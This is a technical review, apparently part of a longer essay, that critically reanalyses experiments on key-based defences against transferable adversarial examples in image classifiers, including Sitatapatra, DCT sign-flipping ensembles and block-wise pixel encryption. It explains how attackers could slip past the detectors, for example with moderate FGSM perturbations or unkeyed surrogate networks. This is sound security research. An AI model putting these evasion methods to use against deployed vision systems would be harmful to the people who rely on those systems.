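| | C&W, learning rate 0.5 | 10.47% | 11.48% | 9.86 / 9.82 | 67.41% |
| | C&W, same rate, high confidence | 4.69% | 4.77% | 15.89 / 17.37 | 99.10% |
| ResNet18 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 50.16% | 59.41% | 0.99 / 1.03 | 1.15% |
| | PGD, 50 steps | not tested | 60.94% | – / 1.03 | 0.29% |
| | DeepFool, 50 iterations | 88.20% | 77.27% | 0.16 / 0.87 | 7.63% |
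| | C&W, learning rate 0.5 | 15.00% | 20.55% | 10.02 / 10.11 | 95.50% |
| | C&W, same rate, high confidence | 10.39% | 15.70% | 14.63 / 12.63 | 98.60% |

The keyed target is more accurate than the baseline in ten of the twelve rows that have one, but several of the gains are tiny. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, C&W still lowers the target's accuracy to near or below the 10% expected from random guessing. The results are more encouraging on LeNet5, where accuracy under high-confidence C&W rises from 15.78% to 29.92% although the perturbation is slightly larger.

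### Was the target stronger, or the attack weaker?

On ResNet18, FGSM leaves the keyed target network with about nine percentage points more accuracy than the unkeyed one. But it also leaves the keyed source network with more accuracy, at 39.29% compared with 18.05% for the unkeyed source. An attack that fools its source less often will usually fool the target less often too, even if the two networks are no more different than they were without keys.

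Dividing the target's error rate by the source's roughly allows for this. The result only approximates a transfer rate, because the two networks may be wrong about different images and both make some mistakes without any attack. But calculating it doesn't require the keyed networks' clean accuracy, which the paper doesn't report separately for CIFAR-10. The table also uses results from another version of the paper, in which Shumailov and colleagues tested a second FGSM setting and trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes.

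| Target errors per 100 source errors under FGSM | Unkeyed | Keyed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 61 | 67 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.06 | 81 | 85 |
| MCifarNet on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 91 | 83 |
| MCifarNet on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.06 | 91 | 87 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | 73 | 57 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, ε = 0.06 | 87 | 76 |

On CIFAR-10, a slightly larger share of the damage transfers between the keyed ResNet18 networks than between the unkeyed ones. The keyed target's higher accuracy therefore seems to reflect a small gain in robustness to a one-step attack, which the captured device also has, and is no evidence that the key made the gradients point in different directions. With keys, the share that transfers is a little smaller for the MCifarNet pair and clearly smaller for the CIFAR-100 pair. In the first-order formula, the keys may have reduced the cosine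 between the gradients on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

The DeepFool rows are harder to interpret. Keys raise target accuracy on MCifarNet from 27.34% to 76.25%, the largest gain in the experiment, but lower it on ResNet18 from 88.20% to 77.27%. The two keyed figures are almost the same, so the difference comes from the unkeyed pairs, and MCifarNet's 27.34% was already hard to explain for such small perturbations. With one pair of each kind, nobody can tell whether the key protected MCifarNet or its two unkeyed networks happened to be unusually alike.

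The fall on ResNet18 looks worse than it is, because the keyed source required a perturbation more than five times as large (0.87 against 0.16). A larger perturbation is likely to affect the target more as well. DeepFool stops when the source's prediction changes, so either the nearest boundary was further away on the keyed source, or the guard's image-dependent scaling made DeepFool's flat approximation of the boundary less accurate and led it to take a longer route. The results can't show which explanation is right.

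### The PGD results have no baseline

PGD matters most to a vendor because it transfers so well between ordinary networks. It left the keyed ResNet18 target with 60.94% accuracy, an error rate of about 39%, compared with 92.57% for the source. Even if every target error came from an example that fooled the source, at most 42% of the examples that fooled the source also fooled the target. Ravikumar and colleagues found almost 90% transfer between unkeyed ResNet18 networks, so at first sight the key cuts transfer by more than half.

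But that comparison assumes that both groups ran the same kind of attack, and they seem not to have. On MCifarNet, raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 lowered source accuracy from 1.14% to zero, but target accuracy stayed at 41.90% and the average size at 0.76. The attack seems to have stopped altering each image as soon as the source got it wrong, since using the extra steps to push images further into the wrong class would have changed both target accuracy and average size. The binary search that the researchers mention for the taboo trap's PGD would have a similar effect.

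Adversarial examples that barely cross the source network's decision boundary also transfer poorly between ordinary networks. The 60.94% may therefore be due as much to the attack stopping early as to the key. Checking this would have required running the same PGD attack on the unkeyed pair, but the baseline table has no PGD row. Running PGD for all its steps at a fixed ε would have been even more informative.

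Shumailov and colleagues also checked whether their defence only appeared to work because it made gradients hard to compute. An attacker can get round such a defence by estimating the gradients another way. The researchers repeated FGSM and PGD with gradients estimated by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the change in the source's output, which takes at least 3,072 runs of the network per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. Target accuracy on ResNet18 changed little, rising from 59.41% to 60.94% for FGSM and from 60.94% to 63.07% for PGD. The target's resistance was therefore probably not due to faulty gradient computation on the source. The check did not cover attacks that go further past the boundary.

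### Blocking an attack and detecting it

Target accuracy measures how often the network still gives the right answer under attack. With a high detection rate, attacks usually trigger a warning, but the target's answer may well be wrong. A warning may be enough for a bank with a guard on duty, but a self-driving car must still decide whether to brake.

In his slides *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, Anderson (2021), one of Sitatapatra's designers, argues for detecting attacks. He says that making a network robust damages its performance on ordinary images, while an alarm often requires less of a sacrifice. If attacks are rare and attackers can't use them at scale, a device could raise an alarm instead of trying to withstand every attack.

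Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a definition that combines the two. A defence succeeds on an image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the limit ε. Tramèr counts rejecting the unaltered image as a failure, since a defence could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

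Sitatapatra's experiment tried only a few attacks. For each one, as with the taboo trap, the relevant measure is the share of images that the target got wrong without an alarm. Sitatapatra doesn't specify whether its detection rate is a share of all adversarial images or only of those that fooled the target, so the last column of the next table gives a range that covers both readings.

| Attack, keyed ResNet18 | Target wrong | Detection rate | Target wrong without an alarm |
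|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 40.6% | 1.2% | 39–41% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 55.3% | 0.8% | about 55% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 69.6% | 20.1% | 49–70% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 76.0% | 93.0% | at most 7% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.35 | 86.4% | 91.7% | at most 8% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 39.1% | 0.3% | about 39% |
| DeepFool, 50 iterations | 22.7% | 7.6% | 15–23% |
| C&W, learning rate 0.5 | 79.5% | 95.5% | at most 5% |

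The detector misses most FGSM examples up to ε = 0.1 but catches more than nine in ten from 0.15 upwards. At 0.02 and 0.05, the alarm rate is close to the 1% allowed on clean images, and for PGD it is well below that, so in these cases an alarm is not evidence of an attack.

With FGSM at ε = 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, an attacker stays below the switch and fools the bank's camera unnoticed on roughly 55% of images. The network would have got a few of those wrong anyway. He doesn't have to know the key or design his attack around the detector. He only has to choose a moderate ε, although he may not know in advance where the switch lies.

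MCifarNet's detector reacted even later. At ε = 0.15, it caught 18.11% of the FGSM examples while the target classified only 17.47% correctly, so at least 64% were misclassified without an alarm. On LeNet5, FGSM at 0.35 reduced the target's accuracy to 30.54% without setting off any alarms. A person would easily notice a change of 0.35, but some systems, such as a camera in an empty vault, run without anyone looking at the images.

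Shumailov and colleagues describe the two modules as complementary because small perturbations fail to transfer, while the large ones that transfer set off the alarm. This holds at both ends of the range, where DeepFool mostly fails on the target and high-confidence C&W examples almost always set off the alarm. But some perturbations in between are large enough to transfer and too small to detect, and an attacker would choose these.

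### The claim of 95% detection

The paper states that on ResNet18 the system can achieve "above 95% detection of all adversarial samples". Its results contradict this if "all" is meant literally. It lists 22 attack settings for this network, including those with estimated gradients, and detection exceeds 95% in four. All four are versions of C&W, with average l2 sizes between 10 and 22. Detection of PGD and DeepFool never exceeds 8%.

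In the version with nine settings, the researchers also report an average detection rate of 55.53% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. This average isn't a reliable summary either, because it depends on which attacks an experimenter includes. Adding more small perturbations would lower it, and adding more large ones would raise it. It is fairer to say that the detector caught more than 95% of the C&W examples, whose perturbations anyone would notice.

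The same network did less well on CIFAR-100. C&W at a learning rate of 0.5 reduced the target's accuracy to 16.41% and set off the alarm on 72.42% of examples, so up to 28% may have been misclassified without an alarm. DeepFool examples set off no alarms, but the target classified 71.33% of them correctly. The number of channels, which the researchers credit for their better results on larger networks, does not explain the weaker results here, because the design is the same and only the classification task has changed.

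These tests were also easy for a detector, since the attacker didn't try to evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten earlier detection schemes and reports that many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in place. Sitatapatra's detector also fails against such attackers when the perturbations are small.

Tramèr proves that detecting adversarial examples is barely easier than blocking them when the attacker may choose any alteration. If a detector succeeds against every change up to ε, one can build a classifier that gives the right answer for every change up to ε/2 and never rejects an image. The classifier copies the detector's answer when the detector accepts an image. Otherwise, it searches within a distance of ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and gives the detector's answer for that image.

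The search always finds something, because the unaltered image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the unaltered image, and the detector accepts no wrong answers within that distance, so the label must be right. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data, and no one knows how to build such robust classifiers just by using more computing time. Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

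The proof doesn't rule out a keyed alarm, because Sitatapatra is only meant to detect examples built on a different network. The search in Tramèr's construction may find an image that fools the target without being detected, but that nobody could have found without the target's key. A secret key could therefore make detection easier than the theorem suggests, though the theorem applies in full to an attacker who has the key.

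### Which module does the work?

To separate the modules' effects, Shumailov and colleagues trained LeNet5 pairs with only the keyed limits on activations and compared them with pairs that also had the guard. One table caption describes the first version as "Guard only", but the text describes the detector's polynomial and the results include detection rates, so the caption is probably a mistake. The researchers compare the versions by their gap, which is target accuracy minus source accuracy in percentage points. A large gap means an attack fooled the source but failed on the target.

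| Attack on LeNet5 | Gap, unkeyed | Gap, detector only | Gap, detector and guard | Detection rate, detector only | Detection rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, ε about 0.08 | 3.98 | 15.78 | 9.14 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.6 | 3.05 | 10.78 | 11.02 | 0.19% | 22.28% |
| DeepFool, 50 iterations | 77.11 | 78.20 | 87.42 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
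| DeepFool, 10 iterations | 9.22 | 1.02 | 9.61 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| C&W, rate 0.5 | 82.81 | 91.02 | 89.61 | 0.00% | 2.35% |
| C&W, rate 1.0 | 59.84 | 90.39 | 78.91 | 0.95% | 4.78% |
| C&W, rate 0.5, high confidence | 11.88 | 57.50 | 25.31 | 2.38% | 16.02% |
| C&W, rate 1.0, high confidence | 5.08 | 45.00 | 12.66 | 6.47% | 24.07% |

In six of the nine rows, the detector alone gives a larger gap than the detector and guard together. The difference is greatest for high-confidence C&W. At a rate of 0.5, with perturbations of similar size, target accuracy was 15.78% without a key, 64.14% with the detector alone and only 29.92% with both modules.

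On LeNet5, the detector module alone blocked attacks, but its alarm almost never went off. Training with the penalty presumably changed the weights enough to make the two networks differ. Adding the guard made the pair block fewer attacks and detect more. The intended roles were the reverse, with the guard blocking attacks and the detector catching those that get through.

On MCifarNet, adding the guard to the detector raised the target's accuracy under FGSM at 0.02 from 21.41% to 42.27%, compared with 24.22% for the unkeyed target. But the guard also raised the source's accuracy under the same attack from 10.70% to 29.77%, so the attack itself had become weaker. Against C&W at a rate of 0.5, target accuracy was about 11% with or without the guard, while adding the guard lowered the detection rate from 89.25% to 67.41%. The guard has no consistent effect across the two networks, and part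 of the variation may be chance because there was only one pair of networks per version.

### Two similar keys

In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues gave several LeNet5 networks different second-order keys and attacked each network with C&W examples built on the others. Two of the keys were nearly alike, permitting ranges of 0 to 0.281 and 0 to 0.225. Examples built on the network with the narrower range produced almost no gap on the network with the wider one, though there was a gap in the other direction. The researchers conclude that attacks transfer between networks whose keys are too similar.

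The permitted ranges suggest an explanation. The strict key's range lies entirely inside the loose key's, so the loose key permits every activation that the strict key permits, but not vice versa. If an adversarial example kept the strict-key source's activations in range, and the loose-key target responded to it similarly, it would pass the target's detector.

Nesting can't be the full explanation. The C&W attack did not constrain activations to stay in range, and staying in range isn't enough for an example to fool the target. The researchers also report that examples from the strict network were easier to detect on the loose one, the opposite of what nesting would suggest. The keys in the main experiment are nested in the same way, yet the ResNet18 detector caught over 95% of the C&W examples.

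Two unkeyed LeNet5 networks had a gap of 82.81 points under the same attack, while the gap between the similar keys was nearly zero. If the attack fooled both keyed networks, the similar keys gave less protection than a new random seed. Perhaps those networks shared a starting point, since the researchers say they could produce a network with a similar key by fine-tuning an existing one. The gap would also be near zero if the attack had failed on both networks. The published comparison of keys gives only the gap and the detection rate, so it does not show which happened.

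One-way transfer also occurs with other defences. In the trapdoor scheme, a designer trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image carries a secret pattern, so that attacks tend to produce something like that pattern and are easy to recognise. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports that adversarial examples transferred well from an ordinary network to its trapdoored version, but poorly in the other direction. Testing only from the trapdoored network to the ordinary one would have wrongly suggested that the two networks resist each other's attacks.

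Sitatapatra's main results cover only attacks transferred from a network with the strict key to one with the loose key. They omit attacks built on an unkeyed network, to which the trapdoored networks were vulnerable.

### How much one pair of networks can show

The unkeyed target networks' accuracies under attack are all multiples of 1/1280, which suggests that the researchers used 1,280 test images. With that many images, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The choice of images could therefore explain MCifarNet's one-point gain under C&W, but not ResNet18's nine-point gain under FGSM.

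Training is a source of error as well as the choice of images, because two runs with the same key can produce networks that are more or less alike. Shumailov and colleagues report no repeated runs that would measure this variation, but the DeepFool baselines of 27.34% and 88.20% suggest it could be large. A convincing test would train, say, ten keyed and ten unkeyed networks of each design, attack each network with adversarial examples made on every other, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

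The experiment includes no images as large as those from a security camera. The bibliography dblp lists the paper by Shumailov and colleagues as a preprint, and there appears to be no independent replication. Anderson says that setting taboos in training "works rather well" as a general idea and that different taboos can serve like cryptographic keys. Sitatapatra's detection results support the first claim for large perturbations. The evidence for the second is much weaker, because the experiment doesn't show that different keys separate ResNet18 networks better than different seeds do under a strong attack of moderate size.

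## What happens if the key scrambles the input instead?

Sitatapatra's keys act on the values that the network computes from the image, not on the image itself. A second family of defences uses the key to transform the image before it reaches the network. The designer picks a transformation T that depends on the key, applies it to every training image, trains an ordinary network f on the results, and builds the same transformation into the device. The bank's camera then computes f(T(x)) for an image x, while the home camera has a different T and f.

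Scrambling the input is meant to make an attack built on one camera reach another camera's network as meaningless noise. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the plain image x, the network receives T(x + δ). When T shuffles the pixels, it shuffles the perturbation too, so a pattern designed for the home camera's network reaches the bank's in a different order. But the bank's network was trained on images shuffled in that same order, so whether the attack still works depends on how far training has undone the shuffle.

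### One secret permutation for the whole image

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) introduced what they believed to be the first defence built on a cryptographic key. A block in front of a standard classifier uses the key to transform the input. They assume a grey-box attacker. The transformation must not depend on the training data, because the attacker could then use the data to learn it. They imagine giving each self-driving car its own key.

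The block's output has to stay hidden too, because an attacker who saw it could easily work out the key. If the block permutes 784 pixels, for example, ten black-and-white test images would be enough. The attacker chooses them so that the ten values at each pixel give that pixel's number in binary. The ten values at each output position then show which input pixel moved there.

The researchers tested a permutation of all 784 pixels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used FGSM and three versions of C&W, which keep down the l2 size of the change, its l∞ size or the number of altered pixels (l0). They seem to have built the attacks on an ordinary classifier without a key. Under these attacks on MNIST, that classifier had an error rate of 92–100%, while the keyed one had an error rate of 9–18%.

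The effect looks large, but the 2018 experiment had no second unkeyed network for comparison. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2020) later added one, trained from a new random start, in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*. The attacked network's error rates are identical in the two papers, so the C&W examples were probably the same. The last column of the table shows the several-channel defence described below.

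| Error rate on 1,000 test images | One keyed network (2018) | One unkeyed network, new random start (2020) | Nine keyed networks, summed (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, C&W l2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| MNIST, C&W l0 | 14.5% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, C&W l∞ | 12.2% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 11.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W l2 | 12.1% | 11.2% | 8.9% |
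| Fashion-MNIST, C&W l0 | 13.5% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W l∞ | 12.6% | 11.6% | 8.8% |

The unkeyed network made fewer mistakes than the single keyed one in every row, so a new random start would have been enough to bring the error rate down from 100% without the secret permutation. The keyed network does slightly better if one counts only the errors that the attacks added. On Fashion-MNIST, they added 0.6 to 2 percentage points to the keyed network's error and about 4 to the unkeyed one's, but the keyed network's error was already 4 points higher before the attacks.

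These attacks were also easy to resist. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers ran C&W with a confidence of 0, which produces examples that transfer poorly even between unkeyed networks.

### Several keyed classifiers and a sum

Shuffling all the pixels destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on, which lowers accuracy on harder images. Taran and colleagues therefore chose a gentler transformation for their 2020 design and combined several classifiers. The system has several branches, which the paper calls channels, and each one processes an image as follows.

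1. A filter compares every pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the pixel with the neighbourhood's mean.
2. The discrete cosine transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, with one coefficient for the strength of each pattern.
3. The system divides the coefficients into four equal quarters. In one of the three quarters that hold finer detail, the key decides which coefficients change sign. For a 32 × 32 image, that quarter has 16 × 16 = 256 positions.
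4. The reverse transform turns the coefficients back into an image, and a classifier trained with that particular key gives a score for each class.

The system adds the scores from all the classifiers and picks the class with the highest total. Suppose three classifiers score the right class 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and the best wrong class 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The second classifier is wrong, but the right class still wins by 1.3 to 1.2. The researchers used three, six or nine classifiers, each with its own key and random start. A further key can determine which classifiers take part.

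Each branch changes only a quarter of the coefficients, and no branch changes the coarsest quarter. Photographs have most of their contrast in that quarter, so the altered images look almost the same as the originals. Leaving it unchanged may also be a weakness, though the paper doesn't test this. An attack made only of coarse patterns would reach every classifier unaltered, whatever the keys.

Taran and colleagues ran a test that applies to the two cameras. The attacker and defender trained the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 images, but with different keys and random starts. The attacker built adversarial examples on his own system, and the researchers then tried them on the defender's. They used the one-pixel attack, which changes one, three or five pixels and finds them by trial and error from the network's outputs, without using gradients. VGG16 in the table is an older convolutional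 design.

| Defender's error rate | No attack | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 3 classifiers | 12.60% | 13.07% | 12.72% | 12.60% |
| VGG16, 6 classifiers | 11.20% | 10.98% | 11.37% | 11.35% |
| VGG16, 9 classifiers | 10.50% | 10.40% | 10.30% | 10.80% |
| ResNet18, 3 classifiers | 9.95% | 9.75% | 10.00% | 10.38% |
| ResNet18, 6 classifiers | 8.40% | 8.17% | 8.35% | 8.39% |
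| ResNet18, 9 classifiers | 7.70% | 7.80% | 7.80% | 8.10% |

The paper reports an attack success of no more than 0.5%, which is the largest rise in the error rate, from 12.60% to 13.07%. The error rate fell in seven of the eighteen cases, so the attack had practically no effect.

The filter in the first step, which replaces isolated pixels that stand out from their neighbours, is a more likely explanation for this than the keys. In another experiment, the researchers ran the one-pixel attack directly against the protected system and let the attacker query it. The attack raised the error rate of an unprotected VGG16 from 10.7% to between 58% and 79%, but it never raised the protected system's error rate by more than about one point. The key can't explain that result, because the system used the right key to answer the attacker's queries.

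The attacker's own system has the same filter, so his examples probably failed even there. If so, the test barely measures transfer. A more useful test would use PGD or high-confidence C&W, and would first check that the examples fool the system they were built on.

The researchers generated PGD examples using a single unkeyed ResNet18, but the attack was remarkably weak. It raised that network's error rate from 9.5% to only 17.9%, whereas PGD normally gets close to 100%. The same examples raised the error rate of a second unkeyed ResNet18 by 4.3 percentage points and that of nine summed keyed classifiers by 1.6 points. Part of that improvement may come from the summing, but the paper doesn't include the right comparison, which would be nine summed unkeyed classifiers with different random starts.

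### Scrambling the image block by block

A gentler way to shuffle pixels is to keep each one close to where it started. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) divides the image into square blocks and shuffles the values inside each block, using the same secret permutation for every block. The blocks stay in place, so the picture keeps its overall layout. A 4 × 4 block of a colour image holds 48 values, and the permutation can move a value to another colour channel as well as to another pixel.

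A longer paper, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), added two more operations, bit flipping and FFX encryption. Both change half of the positions in a block, and the key decides which half. Bit flipping replaces each value v in that half with 255 − v, so a brightness of 30 becomes 225. FFX encryption instead replaces each value with a number between 0 and 999 from a scrambled lookup table, then scales the result back to the range from 0 to 1. The table doesn't preserve order, so two nearly equal brightnesses can end up far apart.

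They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for each operation and block size, then attacked each network with PGD at 8/255. The paper calls this a white-box test because the attacker has the network's weights, but the attacker lacks the key and runs the attack through the defence with a different one. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the network, using the correct key, misclassified after the attack.

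| Block size | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 9.8% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 × 4 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 8 × 8 | 4.0% | 84.3% | 1.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 3.4% | 99.0% | 1.6% |

The same attack succeeded on every image against an unprotected network. C&W with a confidence of 0 hardly ever worked on the keyed networks. On ImageNet, a set of over a million larger photographs, PGD succeeded between 3.8% and 6.6% of the time with 4 × 4 blocks. In the shorter paper, the accuracy of a network with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks fell from 89.66% under an attack with perturbations of 8/255 to 61.60% at 32/255.

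The low success rates need explaining, because an attacker who has the weights should have a great advantage. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a wrong key and 4 × 4 blocks, such networks' accuracy on unaltered images fell to 20% for shuffling, 12.5% for flipping and 18% for encryption, averaged over 100 random keys. The attacker was therefore following the gradients of a network that already misclassified at least four images in five. This test shows that stolen weights are of little direct use without the key, but not that the keyed network is hard to fool. An attacker can instead look for a better key or fit a substitute for the transformation.

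Bit flipping fails almost completely for blocks of 8 × 8 or larger, and AprilPyone and Kiya don't explain why. Perhaps the network learns features that work whichever values the key has flipped. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in a block, so with 192 or 768 values per block, it may be easier for the network to ignore the pattern of flips than to learn it. If so, an attacker could use any key about as effectively as the right one.

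In a test closer to the case of the two cameras, the attacker trains a surrogate with his own key instead of stealing the weights, then builds adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target. With 4 × 4 blocks, this succeeded on 5.07% of images for pixel shuffling, 1.49% for bit flipping and 6.41% for encryption. These are by far the most encouraging figures for any keyed defence so far. By comparison, PGD at 8/255 achieved almost 90% transfer between unkeyed ResNet18 networks in the experiments of Ravikumar and colleagues, although the two papers used different training recipes and attack code. The surrogate also always had a key, which matters a great deal.

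### When shuffling pixels only shuffles the weights

Kiya and colleagues point out that a permutation of pixels is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves the distance between any two images and their inner product (the sum of the products of matching pixel values). A support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, needs only these values for training. In a face-recognition test with 38 people, scrambling the images made no difference to its performance.

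For privacy, which is their main subject, this is good news. For a defence against transfer it is bad news, and the reasoning from here on is not from any of these papers. If a linear classifier with weights w fits the plain images, the same training on shuffled images gives the weights Qw. On a shuffled image Qx it computes

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w\cdot x$$

which is exactly what the unkeyed classifier computes on the plain image. Two such classifiers with different keys are therefore the same function of the plain image, and every adversarial example transfers between them.

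The same thing can happen in a neural network. Take a 2 × 2 greyscale block with the values 2, 5, 1 and 4, and a first layer that reads whole blocks and multiplies the four values by the weights 3, 1, −2 and 4. Its output is

$$2\cdot 3+5\cdot 1+1\cdot(-2)+4\cdot 4=25$$

Now let the key rearrange the block so that the second value comes first, followed by the fourth, the first and the third. The network receives 5, 4, 2 and 1. If its weights are 1, 4, 3 and −2, which are the old weights in the same new order, the output is

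$$5\cdot 1+4\cdot 4+2\cdot 3+1\cdot(-2)=25$$

This holds for any values in the block, and also for perturbations. Raising the first pixel of the plain block by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3 in both networks. If all the later layers are the same, the keyed network has the same outputs and gradients as the unkeyed one, so an attacker can treat them as a single network.

Training won't normally arrive at exactly these weights, but the key doesn't prevent it, and has no more effect than a new random seed. If the first layer's weights start as independent random numbers from one distribution, shuffling them gives a starting point that is just as likely as the original. A network that starts from the shuffled weights and trains on shuffled images then takes the same steps as the unkeyed network, with its first-layer weights in a different order throughout. Unlike Sitatapatra's guard, this kind of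 key doesn't change how fast different parts of the network learn.

A linear layer can undo bit flipping nearly as easily. If values are scaled from 0 to 1, flipping turns x into 1 − x. A weight of −w on the flipped value gives wx − w, and the layer's bias can cancel the constant −w. However, no linear layer can undo the lookup table in FFX encryption.

The identity depends on the first layer reading whole blocks, and an ordinary convolutional layer doesn't. Its 3 × 3 filters move one pixel at a time and use the same weights everywhere. Suppose a row of pixels is x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, and the key swaps the two pixels in each block of two, so that the network receives x₂, x₁, x₄, x₃. On the plain row, one filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour finds x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂ and x₄ − x₃. On the swapped row, finding the first and last of these requires subtracting the right-hand pixel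 from the left-hand one. The filter can't find the middle one at all, because x₂ and x₃ are now at opposite ends of the row and the filter is only three pixels wide.

No single set of shared weights can do all of this. Later layers see larger areas and could repair some of the damage, but a convolutional network with a shuffled input can't simply copy the unkeyed one. The fall in clean accuracy is consistent with this, since a network that could absorb the shuffle wouldn't lose any. Weight sharing is also why the whole-image permutation and the sign flips of Taran and colleagues force their convolutional classifiers to change, although a fully connected first layer could absorb both.

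The identity does apply to vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and first apply the same linear map to every patch. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, shuffled pixels in 16 × 16 blocks for transformers with 16 × 16 patches, so the first layer could undo any key completely. However, their transformers started from weights trained on unshuffled images rather than from random weights. Each key therefore gave the network a different and initially unsuitable first layer, and fine-tuning may not have removed that difference.

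An ensemble averaging four such transformers, each with its own key, kept over 98% accuracy under three gradient attacks. Its accuracy fell to 1.54% under the Square attack, which uses only the system's outputs and needs no key. These results don't apply to ordinary convolutional networks. The same caution applies to *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (2022), because ConvMixer, though convolutional, also starts by cutting the image into patches.

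### Transfer between networks with different keys

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya, 2022) has the most detailed measurements. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the three block operations and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 8/255. APGD-ce, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was the strongest of the four when the source had no key. The table gives APGD-ce's success rate on images that source and target both classified correctly before the attack.

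| Target network | Attack built on an unkeyed ResNet18 | Attack built on a ResNet18 with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no key | 100% (the source itself) | 9.7% |
| Pixel shuffling, 4 × 4 | 99.3% | 25.8% (different key) |
| Pixel shuffling, 8 × 8 | 95.8% | 13.6% |
| Pixel shuffling, 16 × 16 | 56.0% | 6.6% |
| Bit flipping, 4 × 4 | 99.2% | 8.4% |
| Bit flipping, 8 × 8 | 99.4% | 11.9% |
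| Bit flipping, 16 × 16 | 88.1% | 4.2% |
| FFX encryption, 4 × 4 | 81.8% | 4.4% |
| FFX encryption, 8 × 8 | 63.3% | 3.0% |
| FFX encryption, 16 × 16 | 24.4% | 3.7% |

The right-hand column is evidence that using different keys makes attacks transfer less often. An attack built on a shuffled network succeeded on every image when the target had the same key, and on about a quarter when it had a different one. The same-key figure probably comes from attacking the source network itself, so it doesn't show how well attacks transfer between separately trained networks that share a key.

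The results in the left-hand column are much worse for the defence. An attacker who owns a home camera with shuffled 4 × 4 blocks can build his attack on an unkeyed ResNet18 trained on the same public images, instead of on the camera's network. This raises his success rate against the other key from 26% to 99%. Carlini and Wagner had warned that a defence must also block transfer from unprotected networks, and this one doesn't. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that encrypted networks weaken transfer, especially with FFX encryption and large blocks, but their own results contradict this for small shuffled or flipped blocks when the source network has no key.

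In their tests on unkeyed targets of other designs, the same attack from the unkeyed ResNet18 fooled a ResNet50 on 97.1% of images, a VGG16 on 54.4% and a vision transformer on 32.2%. So switching to an unkeyed VGG16 would have protected the bank's camera about as well as shuffling 16 × 16 blocks did, and switching to an unkeyed transformer would have protected it better than every key except encryption with 16 × 16 blocks. The tests did not include a second unkeyed ResNet18 trained from a new random start, so we can't tell exactly how much protection a key adds beyond a new seed.

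Tanaka and colleagues don't explain why attacks transfer in only one direction, but there is a plausible explanation. Shuffling inside a block doesn't change a perturbation that has the same value at every pixel of the block and in all three colours. More generally, the keyed network has to recover the picture's coarse content to classify it, so it will also recover a perturbation that changes that content. Larger blocks leave less room for such perturbations, and the success rate of attacks transferred from the unkeyed network does fall from 99.3% to 56.0% as the blocks grow. In the other direction, a network trained on shuffled blocks may respond to fine patterns that exist only under its own key. An attack made on it would then consist of fine noise, which has little effect on other networks.

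The image size probably made transfer from the unkeyed source easier. Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels a side to suit the transformers, so each original pixel became a patch of about 7 × 7. A smaller 4 × 4 block therefore held 16 nearly identical pixels, and shuffling it mostly mixed up the colours. At the original size, where AprilPyone and Kiya measured a success rate of 5% with a keyed surrogate, a 4 × 4 block contains 16 different pixels, so shuffling changes the image far more. An unkeyed surrogate might succeed less than 99% of the time there, but their experiments don't include one.

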